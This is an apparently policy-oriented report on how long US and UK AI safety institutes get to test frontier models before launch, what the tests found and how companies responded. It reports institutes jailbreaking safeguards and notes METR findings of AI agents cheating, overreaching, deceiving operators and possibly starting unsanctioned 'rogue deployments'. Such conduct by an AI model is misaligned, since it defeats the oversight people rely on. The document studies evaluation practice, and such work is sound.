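UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors from extracting responses to malicious queries". Both institutes noted that other public AI systems had similar weaknesses. They tested only the protections built into the version they received, not other layers such as account monitoring.

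The safeguard test depended less on time than the other parts did, because the institutes wrote no new attack for the upgraded model and one good jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. US AISI recommended spending more time developing jailbreaks in future, particularly as safeguards became harder to break.

### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, and the institutes reported on it on December 18. o1 was an early "reasoning" model, trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The institutes tested it on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards. They may have left those out because the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release, so trying to break them would have revealed little about the final product.

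The early version also had problems calling tools and formatting its output, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they made more repairs and ran everything again. This work took up part of the limited access period. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

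| Test of o1 | Institute | Tasks and attempts | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US AISI | 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 10 attempts each | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 13 tasks, 10 attempts each | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench machine learning tasks | US AISI | 9 tasks, 10 attempts each | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
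| Software engineering | UK AISI | 10 attempts each | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 3 or 10 attempts each | 57% | 58% |

The testers compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any of the others solved and three more, all in cryptography. Its success rate also kept rising with more messages after the other models' rates had levelled off, so it may have been capable of more than it showed within the limit of 100 messages. Security specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of the attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

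On UK AISI's hacking tests, however, o1 scored below the upgraded Sonnet at both skill levels, though the institute found the difference was within the margin of error on most individual skills. The report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's short public account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%.

In biology, US AISI used the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions, with help from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Even with tools, o1 scored somewhat below human experts on the sequence and cloning questions. But when US AISI asked each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the human experts. The institute didn't do this for the 600 sequence questions, citing cost.

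US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, so the multiple-choice format had probably inflated the earlier scores. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 for a length of 379. UK AISI again kept its biology findings private.

On MLAgentBench, o1 scored almost the same on average as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet. The best of its ten attempts averaged 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview, a small difference relative to the uncertainty.

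o1's results on the UK's software and reasoning tests were uneven. On questions that required web browsing, it had the highest average at all three levels of difficulty. On tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview. It seems unlikely that a newer model from the same developer was that much worse at the underlying reasoning, so the faults in how the early version of o1 used tools are a plausible explanation, though UK AISI did not confirm it.

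Both reports include results for the upgraded Sonnet, so they can be used to check each other. It averaged 26.5% on single Cybench attempts in November and 29.8% in December. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI changed the message limit and the number of attempts, and its success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. The institutes tested a pre-release version for the November report and used the released version for comparison in December, so differences between the versions may have contributed to these shifts, along with changes in the tests and chance. A gap of a few points between two models in either report is therefore weak evidence that one was more dangerous.

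### What the institutes left out

The short access window probably shaped the design of both tests. US AISI relied on public benchmarks that computers could score, so it could start testing as soon as it had a working connection to the model. The institutes did not give speed as their reason, and public benchmarks also make results easier to reproduce. They considered laboratory studies with human volunteers better evidence on biology, but such a study would have been very hard to fit in before a launch.

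UK AISI was most explicit about time in its account of o1's hacking abilities. Citing "time constraints", it wrote that it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities", and that more elicitation and manual probing would have been more informative. It had done that sort of probing on the upgraded Sonnet, giving the model hints on tasks it had failed. For o1 it published only automated results and an observation from earlier work on o1-preview. So UK AISI seems to have dropped at least one method from the second test for lack of time.

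In both tests, UK AISI also used a single agent design for its hacking tasks and did not adapt it further to improve results on particular tasks. The institutes wrote that, because of the limited testing period, "real-world users will likely discover additional techniques" that improve the model's performance. They also expected users of the upgraded Sonnet to find better ways past its safeguards.

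Money was another constraint. NIST attributed the preliminary state of the Sonnet findings to "a limited time period with finite resources". In both tests the institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, and they acknowledged that a bigger budget might have brought out more ability. More time would not have solved this without more funding. Neither report states how many extra days would have made the results sound.

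### What the companies knew at launch, and what the public learned later

The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before release, so Anthropic had at least some results before October 22 and OpenAI before December 5. The reports do not give the dates the companies received the findings or describe any change either company made in response.

The institutes did not advise on whether to launch, and wrote that readers should not take their results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic made that judgement itself, and classified the upgraded Sonnet at level 2 of its own safety scale, which did not require the stronger protections of level 3.

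On launch day the public learned little more than that the tests had taken place. Anthropic's announcement included one sentence about the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet. The company's *Model Card Addendum* reported some of its own safety results, including that the model correctly refused 89% of the toxic requests in one collection. It did not mention that the institutes had got past the built-in safeguards with old jailbreaks. That became public on November 19, four weeks after launch.

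OpenAI handled the o1 results similarly. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI (2024) said that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" but that their work was "not included in this report". The results, including o1's extra success with cryptography, came out 13 days later.

Publishing after release helps the developer, because the public report cannot delay the launch. It also gives the institutes longer to check their figures. But customers and outside researchers had no government findings to consult when each model came out, and they have never seen UK AISI's biology results for either model.

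## How many days have the institutes been given?

Public accounts of most government tests show that an institute had the model before release, and often which version, but not the day its access began. The clearest figure is from June 2026, when UK AISI had time for a few hours of work and about two more days of testing on the finished safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before Anthropic launched the model.

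The table covers a selection of ten tests between June 2024 and September 2026. It omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The last column sorts the tests by what an outsider can work out about the access window. "Bounded" means published dates set a limit on the window's length. "Before release" means the institute had access before release, but published dates don't limit how long the window could have been. "None" means the institute had no access before release. No test falls into the fourth class, which is for windows with a published number of days from first access to release.

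| Model and release date | Institute | First access or stated length | Version tested | Kind of access | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 20, 2024 | UK AISI | "Recently" before launch | Near-final model | Not described at launch | Before release |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 22, 2024 | US AISI, UK AISI | "Limited period" | Pre-release version | Included a helpful-only version for US AISI | Before release |
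| o1, December 5, 2024 | US AISI, UK AISI | Limited period | Early version with faulty tool use | Some planned protections missing | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | UK AISI | After release | Not described | Not described | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, May 22 and August 5, 2025 | CAISI (US AISI until June 2025), UK AISI | Before deployment | Several versions of the classifiers | Unprotected to fully protected models, with classifier scores | Before release |
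| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI | Before launch | Representative launch checkpoint | Included a checkpoint with reduced refusals | Before release |
| Mythos 5 (abilities), June 9, 2026 | UK AISI | Before launch | Early checkpoints | Open-ended testing of hacking and autonomy | Before release |
| Fable 5 (safeguards), June 9, 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours plus about two days of testing | Final launch safeguards | Open-ended attacks on hacking safeguards | Bounded |
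| GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 | UK AISI | Several rounds | Safeguards that OpenAI revised between rounds | Live classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | UK AISI | No access, according to press reports | None | None | None |

### Working out the Fable 5 window

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and was meant for everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of approved partners. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the two that it had given UK AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and it quoted the institute's interim findings.

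Within a few hours of getting access, the institute's staff had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack using software tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack safeguards to find weaknesses), gave the same figures on launch day and called the extra time "dedicated testing".

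These figures measure time spent testing, which can be shorter than the access window, but they allow an estimate of the latest date access could have begun. Anthropic published the findings on Tuesday, June 9, so the two days of testing were over by then. If the staff worked through the weekend, those days could have been Sunday and Monday, with the first few hours on Saturday, June 6. If they worked only on weekdays, the two days could have been Friday and Monday, with the first few hours on Thursday, June 4. The window was therefore at least three to five days long, and longer if the institute needed time to write up its findings.

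The maximum length of the window is harder to establish. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, spent five days adapting an older jailbreak to the launch configuration of the safeguards, so that configuration existed by about June 4. UK AISI could have received it then or earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published three days after the launch, says that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards "in the weeks leading up to the launch". That phrase covers all the groups together and may include work on earlier versions.

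UK AISI said it had "a compressed testing window", and Anthropic called it "brief" in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both descriptions fit a few days better than several weeks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, so the launch date determined how long the window was.

The institute had the underlying model for longer than it had the finished safeguards. It had already measured the hacking abilities of early checkpoints of Mythos 5 in three simulated computer networks, making ten attempts at one of them. Attempts can run in parallel, so the amount of work doesn't show how many days the testing took. If the window starts with the first working access to any version of the model, the Fable 5 window was longer than three to five days by an unknown amount. The three-to-five-day figure applies only to the finished safeguards, which the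 institute could not have attacked much earlier.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the version an institute tested more fully than the timing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that CAISI and UK AISI each had a representative launch checkpoint and another with reduced refusals, and that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak. The six hours measure effort, like the two days for Fable 5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave UK AISI a further version, so its access must have lasted well beyond six hours, but there is no way to tell whether it lasted days or weeks.

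The contrast is sharpest in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which separately describes two sets of testers who did similar work. OpenAI wrote that four private red-teaming organizations had access from June 3, 2026, and that their testing lasted more than a month. It described UK AISI's access in some detail but gave no start date, writing only that there had been "several rounds of iterative testing". Both groups could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for dangerous content, and both received the classifiers' labels as they worked. OpenAI also gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies.

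A start date could be commercially sensitive, because rivals could infer from it roughly when a model was ready for testing. That reason is weaker after the launch, and weaker still when the company has published when other testers started. The silence may come partly from the government, since British ministers will not confirm which models UK AISI has received and the institute depends on the companies' goodwill.

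Private evaluators depend on the companies' permission too. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account. METR was still able to list what it had received, including the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought.

METR also publishes its reports sooner than it used to. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of evaluations. The entry covering o1 is dated January 31, 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI released the model. The entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, are dated the day each model was released.

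Companies sometimes publish totals of hours instead of dates. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 put the work of all its testers at "thousands of hours in total". Such totals are a poor guide to how many days testers had, because a thousand hours could be one person's work for six months or a hundred people's work for little more than a day. Results also depend on more than hours. A public competition to break nearly the same safeguards on an older model took about 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, while UK AISI made progress towards one in about two days, though the competitors could not automate their attacks as freely.

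### Outside testers whose dates are known

More information is public about some private testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects testing periods from system cards and METR's reports. Together with the GPT-5.6 system card, these periods allow a rough comparison with the time UK AISI had with Fable 5.

| Tester and model | First access | First results | Release | Access window |
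|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 1 | August 7 | 28 days |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 4, 2025 | November 14 | November 19 | 15 days |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Before release | Before release | April 23, 2026 | At least 8 days, the stated length of the work |
| Four private red teams, GPT-5.6 | June 3, 2026 | During testing | July 9 | 36 days |
| UK AISI, Fable 5's final safeguards | By June 4 to 6, 2026 | Within hours | June 9 | At least 3 to 5 days |

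METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release but described its evaluation as three weeks of work, a week less than the access window. It delivered preliminary results to OpenAI on August 1, six days before launch. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it delivered them five days before launch. For an earlier model, miclchen quotes 15 days from the system card and three weeks from METR's report, so two parties to the same test can publish different lengths.

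Outside testers do not always get weeks. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported eight days of work on two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. METR deliberately kept its test of Mythos 5 quick, running the model on a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a fast upper limit on the model's abilities. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

The 36 days for GPT-5.6 are counted to its general release. OpenAI first released the model in a limited preview, available only to users the White House had approved, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. METR published its evaluation on June 26, apparently the day the preview began. The private red teams had 23 days up to that date. The other 13 days fell between the preview and general release, which OpenAI had delayed at the US government's request. The red teams' long window was therefore partly a result of the delay,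 and it is not good evidence of how much time OpenAI had originally planned to give them.

The red teams also had fewer than 36 days with the finished product, because OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to what they found. UK AISI spent its few days with Fable 5 testing the final safeguards. A fairer comparison would count from the day OpenAI settled on the final GPT-5.6 safeguards, but that date is not public. Even so, a private team that starts five weeks before general release has time to learn how the safeguards work and to try a second approach if the first one fails. UK AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks with software tools during its few days of testing.

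### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the dispute was over whether UK AISI had any access before release. Google made the model free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, and published nothing about safety testing that day. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, because it considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

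A few days later, Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google's spokesperson did not answer. The company had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a longer one on April 28. The longer one mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul and which include a pledge of public transparency. They objected to the late safety report and to Google's failure to say whether UK AISI was among the testers.

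Google DeepMind replied that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and other outside experts. Press reports the same day established that the institute had not received the model before its March 25 release. Both statements can be true, since the institute could have tested the model in the weeks or months after release.

The table counts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case with no pre-release access because any member of the public, including anyone who wanted to misuse it, could use the model from March 25. Google's best defence is that an experimental version is not a full release, so testing it afterwards could still come before the real launch. But going by the label would let a company lengthen the testing window by calling its first release an experiment. Google gave UK AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before releasing it later that year, so releasing models without prior access does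 not seem to have become its regular practice.

The dispute also shows how vague a phrase such as "external testers" can be. For five months, outsiders could not tell whether UK AISI had tested the model before launch or received it only afterwards. Google could have settled this in April by publishing the date on which UK AISI received the model.

### Have the windows become longer or shorter?

The evidence does not show how many days the institutes have been given. Of the ten tests in the table, seven had a window of unknown length, two had no window, and only the Fable 5 safeguards test has a known lower limit. That single case cannot show a trend, and it cannot be reliably compared with the "limited period" of 2024, which might have been shorter or longer than three to five days.

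The Fable 5 figure may not be typical either. Testers who had too little time have a reason to say so, because readers need to know that to interpret the results. An institute that had six weeks and found that enough might never mention it. If so, the published testing periods will tend to be the short ones.

METR's two dated testing windows were 28 days for GPT-5 and 15 days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is weak evidence of a decline, since the coding model was a smaller release and probably needed less testing. Private red teams had 36 days with GPT-5.6, but they did a different kind of test and got some of those days because the government intervened. The US executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days of access, but that maximum is weak evidence of how many days CAISI gets in practice.

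The institutes' access is easier to compare, and it has clearly become deeper. In late 2024, they spent part of their time on o1 working around faulty tool use in an early version. By 2025, according to Anthropic, they were seeing classifier scores and attacking several generations of safeguards, and the company was in touch with them every day at critical stages. In 2026, OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitor. This kind of access saves time, so testers could probably get more done in a day in 2026 than in 2024, although safeguards have also become harder to break, which offsets some of that gain.

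Most of the uncertainty would disappear if each system card gave the dates when an institute first had any version of the model and when it first had the final safeguards. Both dates are necessary because Anthropic and the institutes now have a continuous access arrangement. An institute that has been attacking successive versions of a company's classifiers for a year may know the system well before a new model arrives, so counting only the days with the new model would understate its preparation. But the Fable 5 test shows that an institute with such an arrangement can still get the finished safeguards only a few days before the public does.

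## How much time does a sound test need?

A thorough test of a substantially new frontier model takes about four weeks or more, judging by European Union guidance and the durations UK AISI has published for its own tests. Automated tests alone can finish in a few days. Most of the remaining time goes to human work, such as adjusting the set-up until the model performs well, reviewing what it did and attacking its safeguards. Extra computers do little to speed up this work.

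### The parts of a test

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. In a light test, computers run and grade many tasks. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff run a standard test, which takes another one to two weeks. They tune the set-up to the model, develop new attacks, study individual successes and failures, and bring in some outside expertise. An elevated test, used when there is a large jump in ability, adds full red-teaming by experts and sometimes a study with human participants. It can take several weeks.

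The institute called these tiers a pilot and its "ideal end state", so the durations are closer to plans than to records of finished tests. The table lists the durations by part of the test. It also includes one figure from CAISI's work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which miclchen took from the model's system card.

| Part of the test | Published duration | Can it run alongside other parts? |
|---|---|---|
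| Connecting the model to test systems | No separate figure | No, the other parts wait for it |
| Automated task runs | A few days | Yes, with many attempts at once |
| Elicitation | One to two weeks, shared with transcript review | Partly, since each adjustment depends on earlier results |
| Expert review of transcripts | Included in the figure above | Yes, as runs finish |
| Safeguard red-teaming | At least two to three days in CAISI's test, several weeks for a full exercise | Yes, once the safeguards exist |
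| Study with human participants | Several weeks | Yes, but each participant needs a fixed amount of time |
| Quality checks and writing up | Roughly 4 to 11 days, by subtraction | Only the drafting of background and methods |

The last figure assumes that "a few days" of automated testing means three days, which leaves 4 to 11 days of the one to two weeks. Connecting the model may also take up some of those days. If "several weeks" means three weeks, an institute that waits for each tier's results before starting the next needs 31 to 38 days to complete all three tiers, not including the time to write the final report.

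Automated attempts are easy to run in parallel if the developer allows enough requests. But a single long attempt can't be divided among machines, because each step depends on the one before. Elicitation has the same problem on a larger scale. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, describes evaluators adjusting prompts over successive runs and recording how each change affected the results. Several people can try different ideas at the same time, but any change that builds on an earlier result has to wait for that result.

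Even the automated part needs some human work. A language model often does the grading, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Staff debug the tests after the main run, and a fault found then can force them to run the tests again, as happened with o1.

Studies with human participants are the hardest part of testing to speed up. They compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Researchers have to choose tasks that provide evidence about a dangerous skill without being harmful themselves. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise, but the task still takes each participant just as long. UK AISI uses these studies partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks that level with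 cheaper automated tests. This lets it do much of the slow work between launches.

### What evaluators ask for

UK AISI asked developers for enough time to test rigorously, check the results and report back before deployment, in line with its tiers. It did not specify a number of days. Its other requests also affect how long a test takes. It asked for a helpful-only version alongside the release version, a way to turn the safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. With the helpful-only version, staff don't have to break the safeguards first. The institute also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and for their internal results, which it could use to calibrate its own.

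METR has not named a standard period either, but it seems to consider three weeks short. In its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, as miclchen quotes it, METR says the work took place "over only three weeks".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, gives the clearest number. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. It gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. The commitment also covers independent external evaluators.

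*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* slightly overstates the rule when it describes the 20 days as a requirement in one passage. The code requires that the time suit the risk and the method, including how new the method is. A signatory could defend a shorter period for a familiar test, and a new kind of test might need a longer one. The code also excuses a company from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no one qualified.

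AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure. According to miclchen, it states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for substantially new systems. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though neither document shows how the figure was derived.

Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, just under the 30-day maximum in the US executive order of June 2026. METR also received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before release. UK AISI had much less time with three Anthropic models not in the earlier table of access windows. It received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

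Evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They can use public benchmarks and existing prompts, but they rarely have time to design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests. A short test can still give some confidence that a model isn't far past a dangerous threshold.

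Sometimes a short testing window produces no finding at all. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Readers of a system card could easily mistake a missing finding for a good result.

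### Why a short test gives a lower bound

A test that stops early can miss abilities the model has. This is easiest to see with computing budgets, which testers measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model that solves a task within 10 million tokens has also solved it within 50 million, so the share of tasks solved can level off but never fall as the budget grows. If the share is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget. The score is also a lower bound when testers run out of time for elicitation.

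UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, measured how the token limit affects models' performance on unpublished hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to success rates. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A tester who stops at 2 million could therefore place the model well below a danger threshold that it would cross with a larger budget.

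UK AISI's later work, *More compute, more capability*, suggests that the gap can be large for the most capable models. It measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

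The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low token limit is therefore most likely to cut off the longest tasks, which matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack alone.

Some evaluators have already raised their limits. The tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, though a separate program stopped the attempt if three or more in a row were essentially the same. Allowing repeated answers is reasonably realistic for hacking,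 where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but less so for a laboratory procedure, where each failed try uses up materials and time.

Larger budgets don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the score of every model UK AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in models from every period it examined. If testers see that their own curve has been flat for some time, the score is probably close to the most that set-up can achieve, though a better set-up might still raise it.

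A score can also be too high. Staff who tune their prompts on the test tasks may fit the prompts to those tasks, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. A grading program may also accept wrong answers. More time for checking makes both errors less likely, so a longer test can reduce concern about a model as well as raise it.

More computing can only partly replace more days of testing. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of the 78 tasks in one of the institute's analyses would cost about $7,800 at that average, a small sum for a government institute. These attempts can run at the same time, so an institute with a short window could still use large token budgets. Several rounds of elicitation or a new kind of experiment would be much harder to fit in.

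### Testing early or late

If an institute starts testing early, it has time to work and the developer has time to respond, but the model may change before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that even during a window of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the results no longer describe the version customers get. If the institute waits for the final version, the results will apply to the released model but may come too late for the developer to do much in response.

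Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example of how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The first version UK AISI tested completed the simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With only ten attempts each, the gap could easily be chance. But if it was real, an institute that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model Anthropic's partners received.

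UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release, but it acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be. The EU code's definition of similarity could help, though it was written to let companies reuse one model's safety assessment for another. Under that definition, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no changes in the model or its safeguards that would increase the danger.

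With a similar check, an institute could do its slow work on an early checkpoint and then spend a few days repeating only the automated tests on the final one. If the scores matched, the earlier findings about abilities would probably still hold. If they had risen sharply, the institute would have good reason to ask for more time. This works less well for safeguards, because a small change to a classifier can enable or block a particular attack without affecting any benchmark score.

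### Risks before launch

Some of the dangers arise before a model is launched. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI models with cars and toys, which make sense to test before sale because most of the risk falls on the customer. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse an unreleased model. A model working as an agent inside the company might also pursue aims its developers did not intend, perhaps even during training.

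METR therefore recommended that companies test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely internally, and that they forecast a model's abilities before training it, so that they don't build models they cannot safely handle. It also wanted better security and internal monitoring. It still thought testing before deployment was probably necessary, but did not consider it sufficient.

In early 2026, METR tried an assessment that was not tied to a model launch. It covered February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge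 or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, counted 44 incidents in that report in which agents cheated, overreached or deceived their operators. It argued that lawmakers who focus on testing public products are missing the most significant risks. That goes too far for misuse by outsiders, because a jailbreak that anyone could use is dangerous mainly once the model is public. But the argument is strong for risks inside the company. Postponing a launch does not reduce those risks, because the company usually keeps using the model in the meantime.

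*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that METR ran from August to October 2026. Assessments done on a fixed schedule avoid the rush before a launch, but the first exercise still depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and companies could redact private details. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices.

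### Saving time, and the cost of waiting

Advance preparation is the least controversial way to shorten a test. UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments and approves a draft report before it connects the model, which it calls preregistration. Staff can write the background and methods and decide the form of the results beforehand, but they can't settle the final prompts because those depend on how the model behaves.

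Prepared tests can also become too easy. The longest task in UK AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so UK AISI could not determine how long a task had to be before they would start to fail. More days with either model would not have answered this without harder tasks, which an institute has to build and try out between launches.

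Standing access during development also saves time, because an institute that already knows a company's safeguards can spend the last few days of testing on whatever has changed. The drawback, as METR described, is that an evaluator who depends on a company's continued cooperation may hesitate to criticize it.

Longer tests also burden other people. The developer has to assign staff to support outside testers and may have to postpone the model's release. Customers wait for a better product, and security teams wait for a tool that could find flaws in their systems before attackers do. When UK AISI ran several frontier models against a test copy of its own systems, all of them found problems worth fixing.

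That result also suggests that a short delay may not harm defenders much. The AI Security Institute concluded that "any recent LLM" was likely to give them valuable insights, so they can do useful work with existing models while they wait for the next one. A delay would do more harm if attackers already had a comparable model from another developer, and less if the new model were far ahead of its rivals. A model that far ahead would also most need a long test.

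## What do companies do with findings that arrive just before launch?

In the best-documented cases, companies fixed the specific flaws that government testers had reported and then launched, sometimes before the testers could check the fixes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 even though UK AISI had been unable to verify its final safeguards. It released GPT-5.6 in July even though the institute expected more jailbreaks to turn up.

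| Product and release date | Government finding | Company's response | Testers' check of the last repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, May 22 and August 5, 2025 | Several ways past the classifiers, some found before release and some after | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Testing continued, but no dates are public |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 17, 2025 | Seven universal jailbreaks for biology | Patched all seven | Still to come at launch |
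| ChatGPT Agent, probably after release | Two security flaws | Fixed both within one business day | Not described |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for hacking | Several updates to the safeguards | A configuration problem prevented it |
| GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | Worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported ones | No separate result for the launch version |

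### Repairs to Claude and ChatGPT in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI on September 12, 2025. Companies choose what goes into such accounts, and these two companies had already fixed most of the flaws they described. The accounts are good evidence that the institutes find real weaknesses, but they don't reliably show how often a weakness remains unfixed.

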